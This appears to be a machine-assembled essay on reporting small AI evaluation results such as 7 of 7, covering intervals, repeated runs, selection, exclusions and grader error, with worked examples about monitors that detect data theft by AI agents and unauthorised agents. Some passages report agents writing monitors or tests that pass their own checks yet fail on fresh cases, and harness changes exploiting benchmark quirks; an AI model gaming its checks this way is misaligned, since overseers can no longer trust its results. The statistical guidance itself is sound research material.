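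### A model with a rate for each scenario

Bowyer and colleagues suggest a hierarchical Bayesian model, which gives each scenario its own success rate and treats those rates as scattered around an overall rate. With $\theta$ as the overall rate and $\theta_t$ as the rate for scenario $t$, the model is

$$\theta_t \sim \text{Beta}\bigl(d\theta,\; d(1-\theta)\bigr)$$

The number $d$ controls how similar the scenarios are, and the correlation between two runs of the same scenario is $1/(1+d)$. The prior for $\theta$ is uniform, and the prior for $d$ is exponential with mean 1. To fit the model, a computer draws thousands of pairs of $\theta$ and $d$ from these priors, weights each pair by the probability of the observed results given that pair, and computes the interval from the weighted values of $\theta$.

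They tested the hierarchical model on simulated evaluations with clustered questions, again with as few as three questions. The intervals that ignored the clusters had the wrong coverage, including the Wilson interval, which did well on independent questions. Clustered standard errors also gave the wrong coverage on small datasets. Only the hierarchical model's coverage was close to the stated level at every size. The simulation favored this model by drawing the true values from the same priors the model used, but the failure of the other methods doesn't depend on that.

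This model gives a sensible answer for 7 of 7, unlike the clustered standard error. If the seven episodes come from seven scenarios, the one-sided 95 percent lower bound is 69 percent, the same as with the simple uniform prior. If they are seven runs of one scenario, the bound is about 30 percent.

The 30 percent figure depends heavily on the prior for $d$. If the team were certain the runs were independent, the bound would be 69 percent, and if it were certain they always agreed, 22 percent. Seven successes in one scenario can hardly determine where the bound should fall in this range, because a method that works everywhere would produce them about as often as one that happens to work on this scenario.

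A team that doesn't want to guess the correlation can count scenarios instead of runs. Suppose it runs seven independent scenarios five times each and all 35 runs succeed. If a scenario counts as a success only when all five of its runs succeed, the result is 7 of 7, which gives a lower bound of 65 percent on the share of scenarios the method would pass. The success rate for single runs is at least as high as that share, so the same bound applies to it. Treating the 35 runs as independent would give a bound of 92 percent, but the team could defend that figure only with evidence that the scenarios hardly differ.

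This approach is cautious because it doesn't count the extra runs when estimating the success rate. It still seems the best default for a perfect score, because nobody can check a more generous assumption against data with no failures.

### Which cases the score describes

The right way to count episodes also depends on which cases the claim is about. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes two measures that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on a benchmark's fixed set of questions. Generalized accuracy is its performance on all the questions the benchmark could have included, of which the actual questions are a sample.

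If a method always gives the same result on the same input and passes seven fixed scenarios once each, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 100 percent, and running them again would add no information. Its generalized accuracy is still uncertain, with a lower bound of 65 percent, because it might fail on other scenarios.

If the method's results vary from run to run, its benchmark accuracy is uncertain too. The 65 percent bound then also applies to the average success rate on the seven fixed scenarios, provided the runs are independent. The bound is conservative if some scenarios are harder than others.

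Keller and colleagues tested their methods on 22 language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in many languages). According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, intervals for generalized accuracy were wider than those for benchmark accuracy because they allow for the choice of questions. Some pairs of models could therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, the common method of dividing the standard deviation of the scores by the square root of the number of questions gave valid intervals for generalized accuracy, but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy.

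The report recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, which estimate an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question. These mixed models gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but they require more assumptions about the data.

These statistical models also separate variation between questions from variation between runs of the same question, which shows where repeated runs are worthwhile. A group of the tested language models averaged about 83 percent on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. Results on the table problems varied more from question to question but less between runs of the same question. A second run of a table problem would therefore add less information than a second run of a logic problem.

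Sometimes the seven episodes are the whole population. If a company has had exactly seven data thefts by AI agents, and its monitor caught all seven at the time, the monitor's record is 100 percent and needs no confidence interval. Huang makes the same point about leaderboards, saying that when the entries and results are both fixed, a summary of them is exact, and any interval has to come from some other stated source of randomness.

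But the company will probably care more about the next theft, and its perfect record is only a sample for predicting that. The 65 percent bound applies if the past and future thefts are independent cases of the same kind. If one group carried out all seven with the same tool, the effective sample size is closer to one.

A finite list of cases can also fall between these two situations. Suppose there have been ten thefts, and the company tests a new monitor on recordings of seven chosen at random. If the monitor would miss two of the ten, it has a 6.7 percent chance of catching all seven in the test. If it would miss three, the chance is 0.8 percent. A result of 7 of 7 therefore supports, with 95 percent confidence, the claim that the monitor would catch at least eight of the ten. The bound is 80 percent instead of 65 because the test covered most of the ten thefts.

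### Success on each case and success on every run

A perfect score can also hide failures if researchers combine several runs into one result per case. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, tested a program that looks for unauthorised AI agents on company computers. They ran 12 synthetic agents five times each and counted an agent as detected if the program found it in most of its runs. The program detected 12 of 12, with an exact 95 percent interval of 74 to 100 percent.

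The program detected two of the 12 agents in only three of their five runs. Overall, it succeeded in 56 of the 60 runs, or 93 percent. If detection had required success in all five runs, the score would have been 10 of 12, with an interval of 52 to 98 percent. Canale and Soulis report the two unstable results and say that the headline figures overstate the program's performance.

A majority rule can hide a weakness like this. A program that detects an agent in 60 percent of runs has a 68 percent chance of detecting it in at least three of five independent runs, but only an 8 percent chance of detecting it in all five.

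One of the two unstable agents also shows how repeated runs can mislead. It connected to its language model only occasionally, and the program could detect it only while the connection was open. When the researchers repeated the experiment with administrator rights, the program missed this agent in all five runs, and the total fell to 11 of 12.

The failures came from the timing of the scans, not from the rights. The program scanned the computer three times per run, at nearly the same moments each time, and the agent connected just as regularly, so the program checked almost the same point in the agent's cycle in every run. When the researchers scanned at random intervals instead, the program detected the agent in 15 of 40 scans, or 38 percent. If the 15 scans in the five failed runs had been independent, the chance of all of them missing the agent would have been about 1 in 1,000. The five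 runs were closer to one observation, and with slightly different timing they could as easily have been five successes.

Agents' results can vary between runs even when nothing about the test changes. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on each of 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. Where possible, they set to zero the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Some variation remains even then, for example from rounding in parallel computations and changes in server load.

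They give each task a consistency score and average it over all the tasks. If a share $\hat p$ of the runs on a task succeed, the task's score is

$$1 - 4\hat p\,(1-\hat p)$$

A task scores 1 if all its runs succeed or all fail. It scores 0.36 if four of five runs succeed, and 0.04 if three do.

Consistency was low for all the models, and agents that could solve a task often failed it on some runs. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily, but a broader measure of reliability that includes consistency improved only a little.

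Under this formula, a single run of each scenario can't measure consistency, because $\hat p$ is then always 0 or 1, so every task scores 1 and any agent looks perfectly consistent. Running seven scenarios once each can support a claim about the average success rate, but not about whether the method would succeed on the same seven if they were run again.

Two agents with the same average success rate can differ greatly in how consistently they succeed on a given task. If an agent has a 90 percent chance of success on every task, it will succeed in all five runs on only about 59 percent of them. An agent that always succeeds on 90 percent of the tasks and always fails on the rest will succeed in all five runs on 90 percent. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that developers can find and work around a fixed set of failures, but not failures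 that move from task to task. It asks NIST to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement of evaluation instead of an optional setting.

To show that a method works across scenarios, a team that can run only seven episodes should normally use seven different scenarios. A new scenario provides at least as much evidence for that claim as another run of an old one. To show that the method works every time, the team has to repeat scenarios, and a few repeats are only weak evidence. Five successes in five runs of one scenario are still compatible with a 55 percent success rate on that scenario.

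## How the cases were chosen and scored

None of the intervals for 7 of 7 accounts for scoring mistakes or for a researcher's decisions about which result to report, which episodes to count and when to stop.

### The best of several results

Suppose a team tries ten versions of a monitor, each with a true rate of 70 percent, on separate episodes. Any one version has only an 8 percent chance of scoring 7 of 7, but the chance that at least one of the ten does is

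$$1-(1-0.7^7)^{10} = 0.58$$

If the true rate were 60 percent, at least one version would score 7 of 7 about 25 percent of the time. A team that reported only that version would claim a lower bound of 65 percent, which is above the true rate. With the exact method, this error should occur at most 5 percent of the time.

The chance is smaller when the team tests all ten versions on the same seven episodes, because the versions tend to succeed and fail together. In either case, the team can correct for the selection by dividing the 5 percent error allowance by ten. The lower bound becomes $0.005^{1/7}$, or 47 percent, and holds for whichever version the team picks, provided the team wrote all ten before seeing any results.

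Picking out one subcategory has the same effect. If a benchmark has 20 categories of seven questions and a model's true rate is 80 percent in each, about four categories will show 100 percent by chance. The chance that no category does is about 1 percent.

Selection also inflates the score. The best of ten versions, each with a true success rate of 70 percent, will score 94 percent on average over seven episodes. The inflation is much smaller on large benchmarks. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate that it added 0.9 percentage points to the top score on SWE-bench Verified, which had 173 models and 500 software tasks. Even so, seven of the 13 increases in the top score in 2025 were smaller than that.

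Readers can't correct for model versions they never hear about. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes, let a few companies test several models privately and publish only their preferred model's score. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. Experiments on the real leaderboard also showed gains, even when the underlying models were identical.

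A cleaner solution is to choose a candidate on some cases and score it on others. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) freeze a shortlist of candidates, then repeatedly split a separate set of test items, using one part to choose a candidate and the other to score it. Seven cases are too few for this. If a team used three to choose and four to score, a perfect 4 of 4 would give a lower bound of only 47 percent.

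### Excluded episodes

A score of 7 of 7 may also come from a larger number of episodes. Suppose a team ran ten episodes and excluded three as invalid. If those three would have failed, the full result is 7 of 10, with an exact 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 93 percent. If they would have succeeded, it is 10 of 10, with an interval of 69 to 100 percent.

*Benchmarks as Software* (2026), a paper on the Terminal-Bench family of agent benchmarks, analyses how agents fail. It first excludes the roughly 27 percent of trials affected by crashes, provider interruptions and other infrastructure errors.

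Excluding an episode is harmless if the reason is unrelated to whether the method would have succeeded. An outage at the model's provider usually meets this condition, but a crash may not, because the agent could have caused it by using up the computer's memory. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents on making software faster, therefore counts running out of memory or time as a failure and replaces runs that an outage interrupted. For its eight main agents, it lists 768 scored runs and 414 unscored ones, with a reason for each group. It chose runs by when they finished and whether they were valid, not by their scores.

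*ETA* (2026), a paper on agents for embodied tasks, recommends that researchers fix the exclusion rules and the main denominator before seeing any results. A more cautious option is to count every unscored run as a failure, as *From Evidence to Action* (2026) does in one of its comparisons. This changes the result little when nearly all the planned runs have scores, but for the team with three exclusions it would turn 7 of 7 into 7 of 10.

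### Stopping when the score looks good

A team might stop after seven episodes because its record is still perfect. Stopping for this reason does not invalidate the exact lower bound, as long as the team counts from the first episode and would have dropped the claim after any failure.

Suppose the true rate is 60 percent. A score of 5 of 5 gives a lower bound of 55 percent, which is correct, but 6 of 6 gives 61 percent, which is too high. The team can report a wrong bound only if its first six episodes all succeed, which has a 4.7 percent chance. Stopping later doesn't raise this chance, because every longer perfect record also begins with six successes.

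The guarantee no longer holds if the team keeps testing after a failure until the score looks good again. Scores of 7 of 7, 11 of 12, 14 of 16 and 17 of 20 all have one-sided lower bounds just above 65 percent. If the true rate is exactly 65 percent, the chance of 7 of 7 is 4.9 percent, but the chance of reaching at least one of the four scores is 9.9 percent. A team that kept testing indefinitely would eventually reach a score that seemed to rule out the true rate.

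Restarting the count after a failure is worse. A method with a true success rate of 70 percent takes an average of 37 episodes to produce seven successes in a row. A team that reports only those last seven episodes would report a perfect score.

The lower bound for 7 of 7 is therefore valid under any of these stopping rules:

- The team fixes the number of episodes in advance.
- It stops when its time or money runs out, whatever the results are.
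- It stops at the first failure or after seven episodes, whichever comes first.

A team that wants to check results repeatedly and continue testing after failures needs an anytime-valid interval, which can be very wide for so few episodes. A simple version in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a lower bound of only 24 percent for 7 of 7.

### Cases used in development

A method can also score well because its developer adjusted it to the test cases. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) gives an example with monitors written by AI agents. The coding agent Codex wrote 40 programs to play Seaquest, an arcade game in which a submarine rescues divers. The researchers then asked the agent that wrote each program to write a monitor that would raise an alarm if the program stopped working. The agent could run its program on up to ten normal episodes, study the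 recordings and test the monitor on them.

The researchers tried several instructions for the agents. After a plain request, the monitors raised false alarms on 0.8 percent of normal evaluation episodes but missed 25 percent of the failures. When they told the agents to record every kind of object and the range of every number, the monitors missed no failures but raised false alarms on 99.8 percent of normal episodes.

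The researchers then added a calibration requirement. They warned the agents that ranges measured on a few episodes are too narrow, and told them to keep only quantities whose ranges also held on normal episodes set aside for checking. An agent could finish only when at least four such episodes raised no alarm. In every session, the final test, on a median of six of the agent's own recorded episodes, raised no alarm. But every monitor raised alarms on at least 90 percent of its program's normal evaluation episodes, and the overall rate was 99.6 percent.

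Chance can't explain this gap. If a monitor raises false alarms on 90 percent of normal episodes, the probability that it raises none on six fresh episodes is $0.1^6$, or one in a million. With four episodes it is one in 10,000, and all 40 monitors passed. Taken at face value, six episodes without a false alarm would have shown with 95 percent confidence that the false-alarm rate was at most 39 percent.

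More likely, the recordings were no longer a fresh sample. Suppose an agent measures the range of some quantity on six episodes and keeps it only if four more episodes fall within that range. A new episode falls outside the range if its value is the highest or lowest of all eleven. The probability of that is 2/11, or 18 percent. It would be the same if the agent had measured the range on all ten episodes, so the four it set aside have become part of the measurement. If a monitor tracks 20 such quantities and they vary independently, a new episode will set off at least one alarm 98 percent of the time.

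Agents that improve other agents have the same problem. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) studies automatic changes to an agent's harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. The changes had raised scores on the tasks used to develop them. In a separate test, the researchers developed changes on 45 tasks, selected a version using 10 others and tested it on another 34. The average success rate on those 34 tasks was 63.2 percent both with and without the changes.

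Separate test cases can fail to reveal overfitting if they resemble the development cases too closely. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) found a quirk shared by the development, selection and test questions of one benchmark, so an agent that learned to exploit it also improved on the test questions.

### Reusing a benchmark without fooling oneself

Collecting new cases for every round of development is often impractical. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for a self-improving agent to keep using one evaluation set. The method is meant to prevent false promotions, in which the agent adopts a change that doesn't really help. These result from picking the best of several candidates, running many tests, and writing new candidates with knowledge of how earlier ones did on the same cases. Standard corrections handle only the first two causes.

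Their method, REUSE, keeps the scores secret. The agent that proposes changes learns only which change, if any, the evaluation accepted, so the evaluation set can influence later candidates only through this list of decisions. The number of possible lists is finite, and REUSE divides one error allowance $\alpha$ among all of them. In round $t$, after $p$ accepted changes and with $K$ candidates per round, each candidate gets

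$$\delta = \frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,\binom{t-1}{p}K^{p+1}}$$

The last two factors in the denominator count the possible lists of decisions and the candidates in the current round. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, every change the agent ever adopts is a real improvement.

Seven cases are far too few for this method. With $\alpha$ at 5 percent and eight candidates, each candidate's allowance in the first round is 0.16 percent, and half of that, 0.08 percent, goes to testing whether the change helps. Even if a candidate succeeded on all seven cases and the old version failed on all seven, the p-value would be $0.5^7$, or 0.8 percent, about ten times the limit. The candidate would need at least 11 cases where it succeeded and the old version failed, and none where the reverse happened.

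Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a program that classifies types of forest, with 30 runs of 200 rounds at each of two evaluation-set sizes. They judged each adopted change on 50,000 examples that no method had used. With 2,000 evaluation examples, a rule that simply adopted the best-scoring candidate made 75 false promotions, about 19 percent of all its promotions. The worst rule's rate was 20.7 percent. REUSE made no false promotions. It adopted far fewer changes than the rule that took the best-scoring candidate, but improved final accuracy by almost as much (7.02 percentage points, compared with 7.04).

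A simpler rule that divided the error allowance evenly among all the tests also made no false promotions, so the experiment doesn't show that allowing for every possible list of decisions was necessary. The simpler rule improved accuracy by only 2.35 points with 2,000 examples, though. The main evidence for the third correction is the mathematical proof, which requires that nothing about the evaluation set leaks out except the decisions.

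### Wrongly scored episodes

The usual interval for 7 of 7 describes how often the grader passes an episode, which may differ from how often the method succeeds. If the grader passes every real success and also 10 percent of failures, the pass rate is $p + 0.1(1-p)$, where $p$ is the true success rate. A lower bound of 65.2 percent on passes then gives

$$p = \frac{0.652-0.1}{0.9} = 0.613$$

or about 61 percent on real successes. A grader that passes half of all failures would lower the bound to 30 percent.

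*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the general formula for the case where a language model is the grader:

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{\text{pass rate} + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Here $q_0$ is the share of failures that the grader rejects, and $q_1$ is the share of successes that it passes. If $q_1$ is 1, the formula gives a success rate of 100 percent for a pass rate of 100 percent, whatever $q_0$ is, so grader error affects only the lower bound. If the grader rejects 5 percent of successes and $q_0$ is 90 percent, the formula gives a success rate of 106 percent for a perfect score.

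A badly designed grader can produce a perfect score on a much larger sample. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. The agent's automatic quality gate passed 100 of 100 conversations, which would normally support a lower bound of 97 percent. People who read the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects. The gate could fail a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't respond or broke a fixed rule. An AI judge had noted suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, but nobody had connected its notes to the gate.

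Wrong passes are also common in software benchmarks. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) examined 1,854 patches that had passed their tests, judged 26.1 percent wrong and left another 37.3 percent undetermined. At a rate of 26 percent, about two of seven passes would be wrong. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an audit of one agent's successes on SWE-bench. The agent's score fell from 12.47 to 3.97 percent after the auditors removed cases where the task description leaked the solution or the tests were too weak.

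Some easy checks can catch a bad grader. *Incident-Arena* (2026), which tests agents on repairing broken software services, runs every task once with a known good solution, which should pass, and once with no action, which should fail. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* found real defects in a benchmark by using an agent that only repeated its instructions. When an evaluation has only seven episodes, a person can also read them all and check every pass by hand, which is more useful than applying a correction formula to the results.

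### Cases easier than real use

Even when the cases are fresh and scored correctly, the result applies only to cases of that kind. Suppose the seven episodes represent 60 percent of the situations where a method will be used, and the other 40 percent are untested. If the lower bound on the success rate is 65 percent for the tested kind, it is only 39 percent overall (0.60 × 0.65), because the method might fail in every untested situation.

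A good score in the original Seaquest game is weak evidence that a program will do well when the game changes. Cao and colleagues ran the 40 programs under each of 25 changes, such as divers that swim away from the submarine. In 295 of the 1,000 combinations, or about 30 percent, the program kept less than half of its original performance. The researchers chose these changes to test the programs, so the 30 percent isn't an estimate of how often the programs would fail in ordinary use.

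Test cases can be unintentionally easy, because developers tend to start with situations that are easy to set up and score. Agents that write their own tests have a similar problem. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) found that weaker agents often broke working strategies but kept the easy tests they had written. Stronger agents were more stable but could still misjudge how well they would do when conditions changed. If the method is already in use, drawing the seven episodes at random from real use avoids favoring easy cases.

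### Room for exploration

Researchers can reasonably reply that early work has to explore, because nobody knows at the start which prompt, monitor or set of cases will be informative. A team that had to fix everything in advance would learn very little. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) accepts that a researcher who tries fifteen prompts before settling on one hasn't necessarily done anything wrong. It still asks researchers to document the attempts and to treat exploratory findings as hypotheses for a later test.

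That later test needs a fresh sample. Suppose a team picks the best of ten versions, each with a true rate of 70 percent, and runs it on seven new episodes. The chance that at least one of the ten would get a perfect score in the first round was 58 percent, but the chance that the chosen version gets one on the new episodes is only 8 percent. If it scores 7 of 7 again, the usual bound of 65 percent applies without any correction. The team shouldn't combine the two results into 14 of 14, which would give a bound of 81 percent, because it chose the version for its success in the first seven.

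The team also has to set its rules before the new test. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) explored 11 configurations on 14 existing models, then registered its data, configurations, exclusion rules and measures in March 2026. It ran the confirmatory test on Grok 4.20, which didn't exist at the time of registration, so cheating would have been difficult.

Readers need a full account of what the team tried, including what didn't work. Cao and colleagues list all 120 predictions they registered, of which 69 held and 36 failed. One failed prediction was that the calibration requirement would reduce false alarms to 10 percent or less. If they had reported only the agents' own final tests, readers would have seen 40 of 40 monitors with no false alarms.

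## How sample sizes are reported, and how to report 7 of 7

Many evaluation papers give no measure of uncertainty for their main result. According to Arawjo, the 2025 review *Measuring what Matters* found that only 16 percent of more than 400 published benchmark papers report any statistics. An interval around a single score is one kind of statistic, so by this count at most 16 percent of the papers give one. The review examines whether language model benchmarks measure what they are supposed to, and it recommends statistical methods for comparing models.

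A newer audit, *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026), is a little more encouraging. It covers 28 papers on models that choose among options supplied by the caller instead of writing text. All 28 appeared between 19 and 24 September 2026, and most tested Jev, a model that TypeSafe released on 15 September. Of the 27 papers that evaluated a model, 15 gave a confidence interval or a significance test for their headline results. These papers were written within days of a product launch, so the share may differ elsewhere. A paper could also count among the 15 by testing the difference between two models without giving an interval for either score.

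Three of the audited papers reported perfect scores with counts. Tang and Zheng list no interval or test for any of them. The table adds the exact one-sided 95 percent lower bound for each score.

| Task | Reported score | Different cases | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract checks | 63 of 63 | up to 63 | 95% |
| Scientific choices | 100 of 100 | 20 | 86% |
| Games won | 4 of 4 | 4 | 47% |

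The count of 100 comes from asking 20 questions five times each. A reader who took it for 100 independent answers would calculate a lower bound of 97 percent instead of 86 percent. The games were compared with a single game played by a simpler controller, which faced an easier opponent and reached the time limit without winning. Even if the opponents had been equal, the one game without a win would be the simpler controller's one time in five by chance alone.

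These gaps are partly due to software. Arawjo notes that two popular evaluation tools, Weave and promptfoo, offered no measure of uncertainty when the evalstats paper appeared, and that ChainForge, Arawjo's own earlier tool, drew bar charts without error bars. A researcher who gets 7 of 7 and accepts the default output of such a tool sees a score of 100 percent with no measure of uncertainty.

### What the guidance asks for

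Official guidance recommends reporting uncertainty but contains little about small samples. NIST announced a draft, NIST AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. One of the draft's three parts covers analysing and reporting results. According to the trade publication Executive Gov, it recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and suitably qualified claims. Arawjo says that proposed guidelines from NIST and the Canadian AI Safety Institute call for confidence intervals but don't recommend a method for small samples.

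In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed *Best Practice*, a guide for outside evaluators. The network is a group of government bodies from ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. *Best Practice* asks for "appropriate uncertainty quantification, such as standard errors, confidence intervals, or credible intervals." It builds on NIST AI 800-2 and still cites the January draft. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guide as the network's first.

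Those options differ greatly for 7 of 7. The usual standard error is zero, so a team could report "100 percent, standard error 0" and technically provide one of the listed measures. The word "appropriate" presumably rules this out, but a reader who doesn't already know about the problem won't learn of it from the guide. The checklist for authors at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has a similar gap. It warns against symmetric error bars that extend outside the possible range, which rules out an interval of 60 to 112 percent for 6 of 7 but not one of 100 to 100 percent for 7 of 7.

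The network's guide also recommends using a power analysis, where possible, to decide how many test items to use, and running several trials per item to measure how much results vary between runs. It does not cover how to interpret results or evaluate agents, although it says many of its practices also apply to agent evaluations, which are often the smallest.

One of the guide's recommendations can produce a very small sample. The guide advises evaluators to explore on two to five items, tune their prompts and settings on 70 to 80 percent of the items, and report results only on the remaining 20 to 30 percent, which protects the final score from overfitting. But a team that has 35 items left after exploration and tunes on 80 percent of them will report its result on only seven items. The guide calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute size of the exploratory or tuning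 set usually matters more. With so few items, the size of the evaluation set matters at least as much, and a team might do better to tune on fewer items and test on more.

### A published 7 of 7

The 7 of 7 result appears in *Multi-Model Synthetic Training for Mission-Critical Small Language Models* (Platt and Nayak, 2025). Platt and Nayak trained a small language model to answer questions about vessel-tracking data from US waters. Two larger models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, wrote the 21,543 questions and answers. Platt and Nayak then scored 100 randomly chosen responses by hand and found 75 correct. Seven of the 100 were about anomaly detection, such as finding ships moving unusually fast, and all seven were correct.

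Their table gives the anomaly-detection result as 1.000, with a 95 percent interval of 0.646 to 1.000. They say they used the Wilson method because it suits small samples, and that the interval is wide because there were only seven questions. This is good reporting because a reader can see that the perfect score is compatible with a true rate of 65 percent, and can check the calculation.

The table has no column for counts, though. The text gives the size of one other category, movement analysis, which had 13 questions. The reader has to work out the remaining four from their scores and intervals:

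| Question type | Score in the paper | Implied count |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | 1.000 | 7 of 7 |
| Pattern detection | 0.833 | 10 of 12 |
| Trajectory prediction | 0.815 | 22 of 27 |
| Vessel count | 0.706 | 12 of 17 |
| Data analysis | 0.652 | 15 of 23 |
| Movement analysis | 0.615 | 8 of 13 |

These add up to 74 of 99, but the overall result is 75 of 100, so one correct answer seems to be missing from the breakdown. Printed counts would have made this small discrepancy easy to spot.

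The paper's conclusions from the perfect score are a bigger problem. Platt and Nayak contrast the 7 of 7 on anomaly detection with the 8 of 13 on movement analysis, and suggest that anomaly detection is simpler because it relies on clear thresholds. The scores are weak evidence for this, though it may well be true. Fisher's exact test for the difference gives a p-value of 0.11, and if the model answered anomaly questions correctly only 75 percent of the time, the same as its overall rate, it would still score 7 of 7 about 13 percent of the time. The discussion later credits the use of two models to write the training data with helping to produce "100% accuracy" on anomaly detection, without giving the interval or mentioning that the figure is based on only seven answers.

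Platt and Nayak probably had the data for a much better estimate, because they also scored 500 responses automatically. One in 12 of the questions written for each scene was about anomalies, so about 42 of those responses should be answers to anomaly questions. If the model got all 42 right, the Wilson interval would run from 92 to 100 percent. The paper gives the automated result for trajectory prediction, 82.6 percent, but not the one for anomaly detection.

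Each scene in the dataset, a sample of 200 to 500 vessels, produced only one anomaly question, so the seven questions should come from seven different scenes. This addresses one concern about whether the questions are independent, and stating it in the paper would have strengthened the result.

Readers also need to know what counted as a correct answer. An answer was correct if every number in it was within 10 percent of the reference answer. The reference answers came from GPT-4o and o3-mini, so the score depends on those models having been right. For anomaly detection, readers also need to know how many of the seven scenes contained an anomaly, which Platt and Nayak don't report. If most scenes had none, a model that always answered "nothing unusual" would score well but be useless in practice.

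A short sentence could give most of the missing information: "Of the 100 answers we scored by hand, 7 were to anomaly-detection questions, each about a different scene, and the model got all 7 right (95% Wilson interval 65 to 100 percent)." The next sentence could give the number of scenes that contained a real anomaly.

### Building the sentence

Suppose a team tests a new monitor for data theft by AI agents. It writes eight attacks and runs each once. An outage at the model provider ends one run before the attack begins, and the monitor catches the other seven. The team's previous monitor catches four of the same seven. A poor abstract might report this as follows:

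> The new monitor achieves perfect coverage of data theft, compared with 57 percent for the previous monitor.

The team can repair this in five steps.

1. **Put the count before the percentage.** "The new monitor caught 7 of 7 attacks (100 percent)." The verb should also say what succeeded. "Caught" is clearer than "covered", particularly if the methods section defines it, for example as an alarm before any data leaves the company. Tang and Zheng describe a system whose outputs were in the right format 100 percent of the time while only 55.4 percent of its answers were correct.

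2. **Give the interval and name the method.** "Exact 95% confidence interval 59 to 100 percent." The exact one-sided bound of 65 percent is the better choice when the perfect score stands alone and the claim is "at least". This team also reports a score of 4 of 7, which needs an upper limit as well, so it is simplest to use two-sided intervals for both.

3. **Say how many scenarios were different.** "Seven different attacks, one run each." Without this, a reader can't distinguish seven attacks from one attack repeated seven times. The wording also shows whether the result is about these particular attacks or a wider population of similar ones, a distinction that NIST draws in AI 800-3.

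4. **Account for every run.** "An outage ended an eighth run before the attack began." A sceptical reader can now count the lost run as a failure, which gives 7 of 8 and an exact interval of 47 to 99.7 percent.

5. **State the claim that the result supports.** Seven successes show that the monitor can catch several kinds of attack. They don't show that it is better than the previous monitor, because McNemar's exact test on the seven shared attacks gives a p-value of 0.25.

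The corrected abstract is longer, but it makes a claim that the evidence can support:

> In a small test, the new monitor caught 7 of 7 attacks (exact 95% confidence interval 59 to 100 percent). The attacks were all different, and each was run once. The previous monitor caught 4 of the same 7, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.25). An outage ended an eighth run before the attack began.

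If the journal allows only one sentence, the team can keep "caught 7 of 7 different attacks (exact 95% interval 59 to 100 percent)" and move the rest to the results section. The previous monitor's score should move too, because readers who see "compared with 4 of 7" without the p-value may conclude that the new monitor is better.

The methods section should describe how the team chose the attacks, whether it used any of them during development, how many versions of the monitor it tried, when it decided to stop, and who checked the scoring. Tang and Zheng also ask for the exact model version and the date of the run, because a company can change a hosted model without changing its name. The international network's guide adds the provider, since two providers can serve the same model with different capabilities.

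In the network's guide, preregistration includes drafting the report of the results before the test begins. For a small evaluation, the draft could be a single sentence with a blank: "The monitor caught __ of 8 different attacks, each run once." If the final denominator is 7, the team then has to explain why, and it can't switch to whichever subcategory happened to reach 100 percent.

The same score needs a different sentence if the team obtained it in another way:

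| How the team got 7 of 7 | What it could write |
|---|---|
| It ran one attack seven times | "The monitor caught one attack in 7 of 7 runs (exact 95% interval for this attack 59 to 100 percent). We tested no other attacks." |
| It tried ten versions on the same attacks and picked the best | "The best of ten versions caught 7 of 7 attacks (one-sided 95% lower bound, corrected for the choice of version, 47 percent)." |
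| It used the seven attacks to develop the monitor | "The monitor catches all 7 attacks that we used to develop it. We have not tested it on new ones." |
| The monitor was running during the only seven thefts on record | "The monitor caught all 7 thefts on record." |

The last two sentences have no interval. The usual interval would be misleading for attacks that influenced the monitor's design, and a complete record of past thefts doesn't need one.

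### Tables and charts

A table should have a column for the count and a column for the interval. It should use the same interval method in every row, including those without a perfect score, because readers will compare the rows.

| Monitor | Attacks caught | Exact 95% interval | Different attacks | Runs per attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 7 of 7 | 59 to 100% | 7 | 1 |
| Previous | 4 of 7 | 18 to 90% | 7 | 1 |

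A note below the table can explain the lost run. Whole percentages are precise enough, since switching from the exact method to the Wilson method would move the new monitor's lower limit by more than five points. The p-value still belongs in the text because the heavy overlap between the two intervals is not a test of the difference.

Charts cause more trouble, because many show the standard error as a bar of equal length above and below the score. For 7 of 7, that bar has no length. The chart then shows the new monitor's score with no visible error and the previous monitor's with a long error bar, so the new result looks more certain as well as better. The repair is to give the plotting software separate distances for the two sides:

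```python
from scipy.stats import binomtest
import matplotlib.pyplot as plt

names = ["New", "Previous"]
caught = [7, 4]
n = 7

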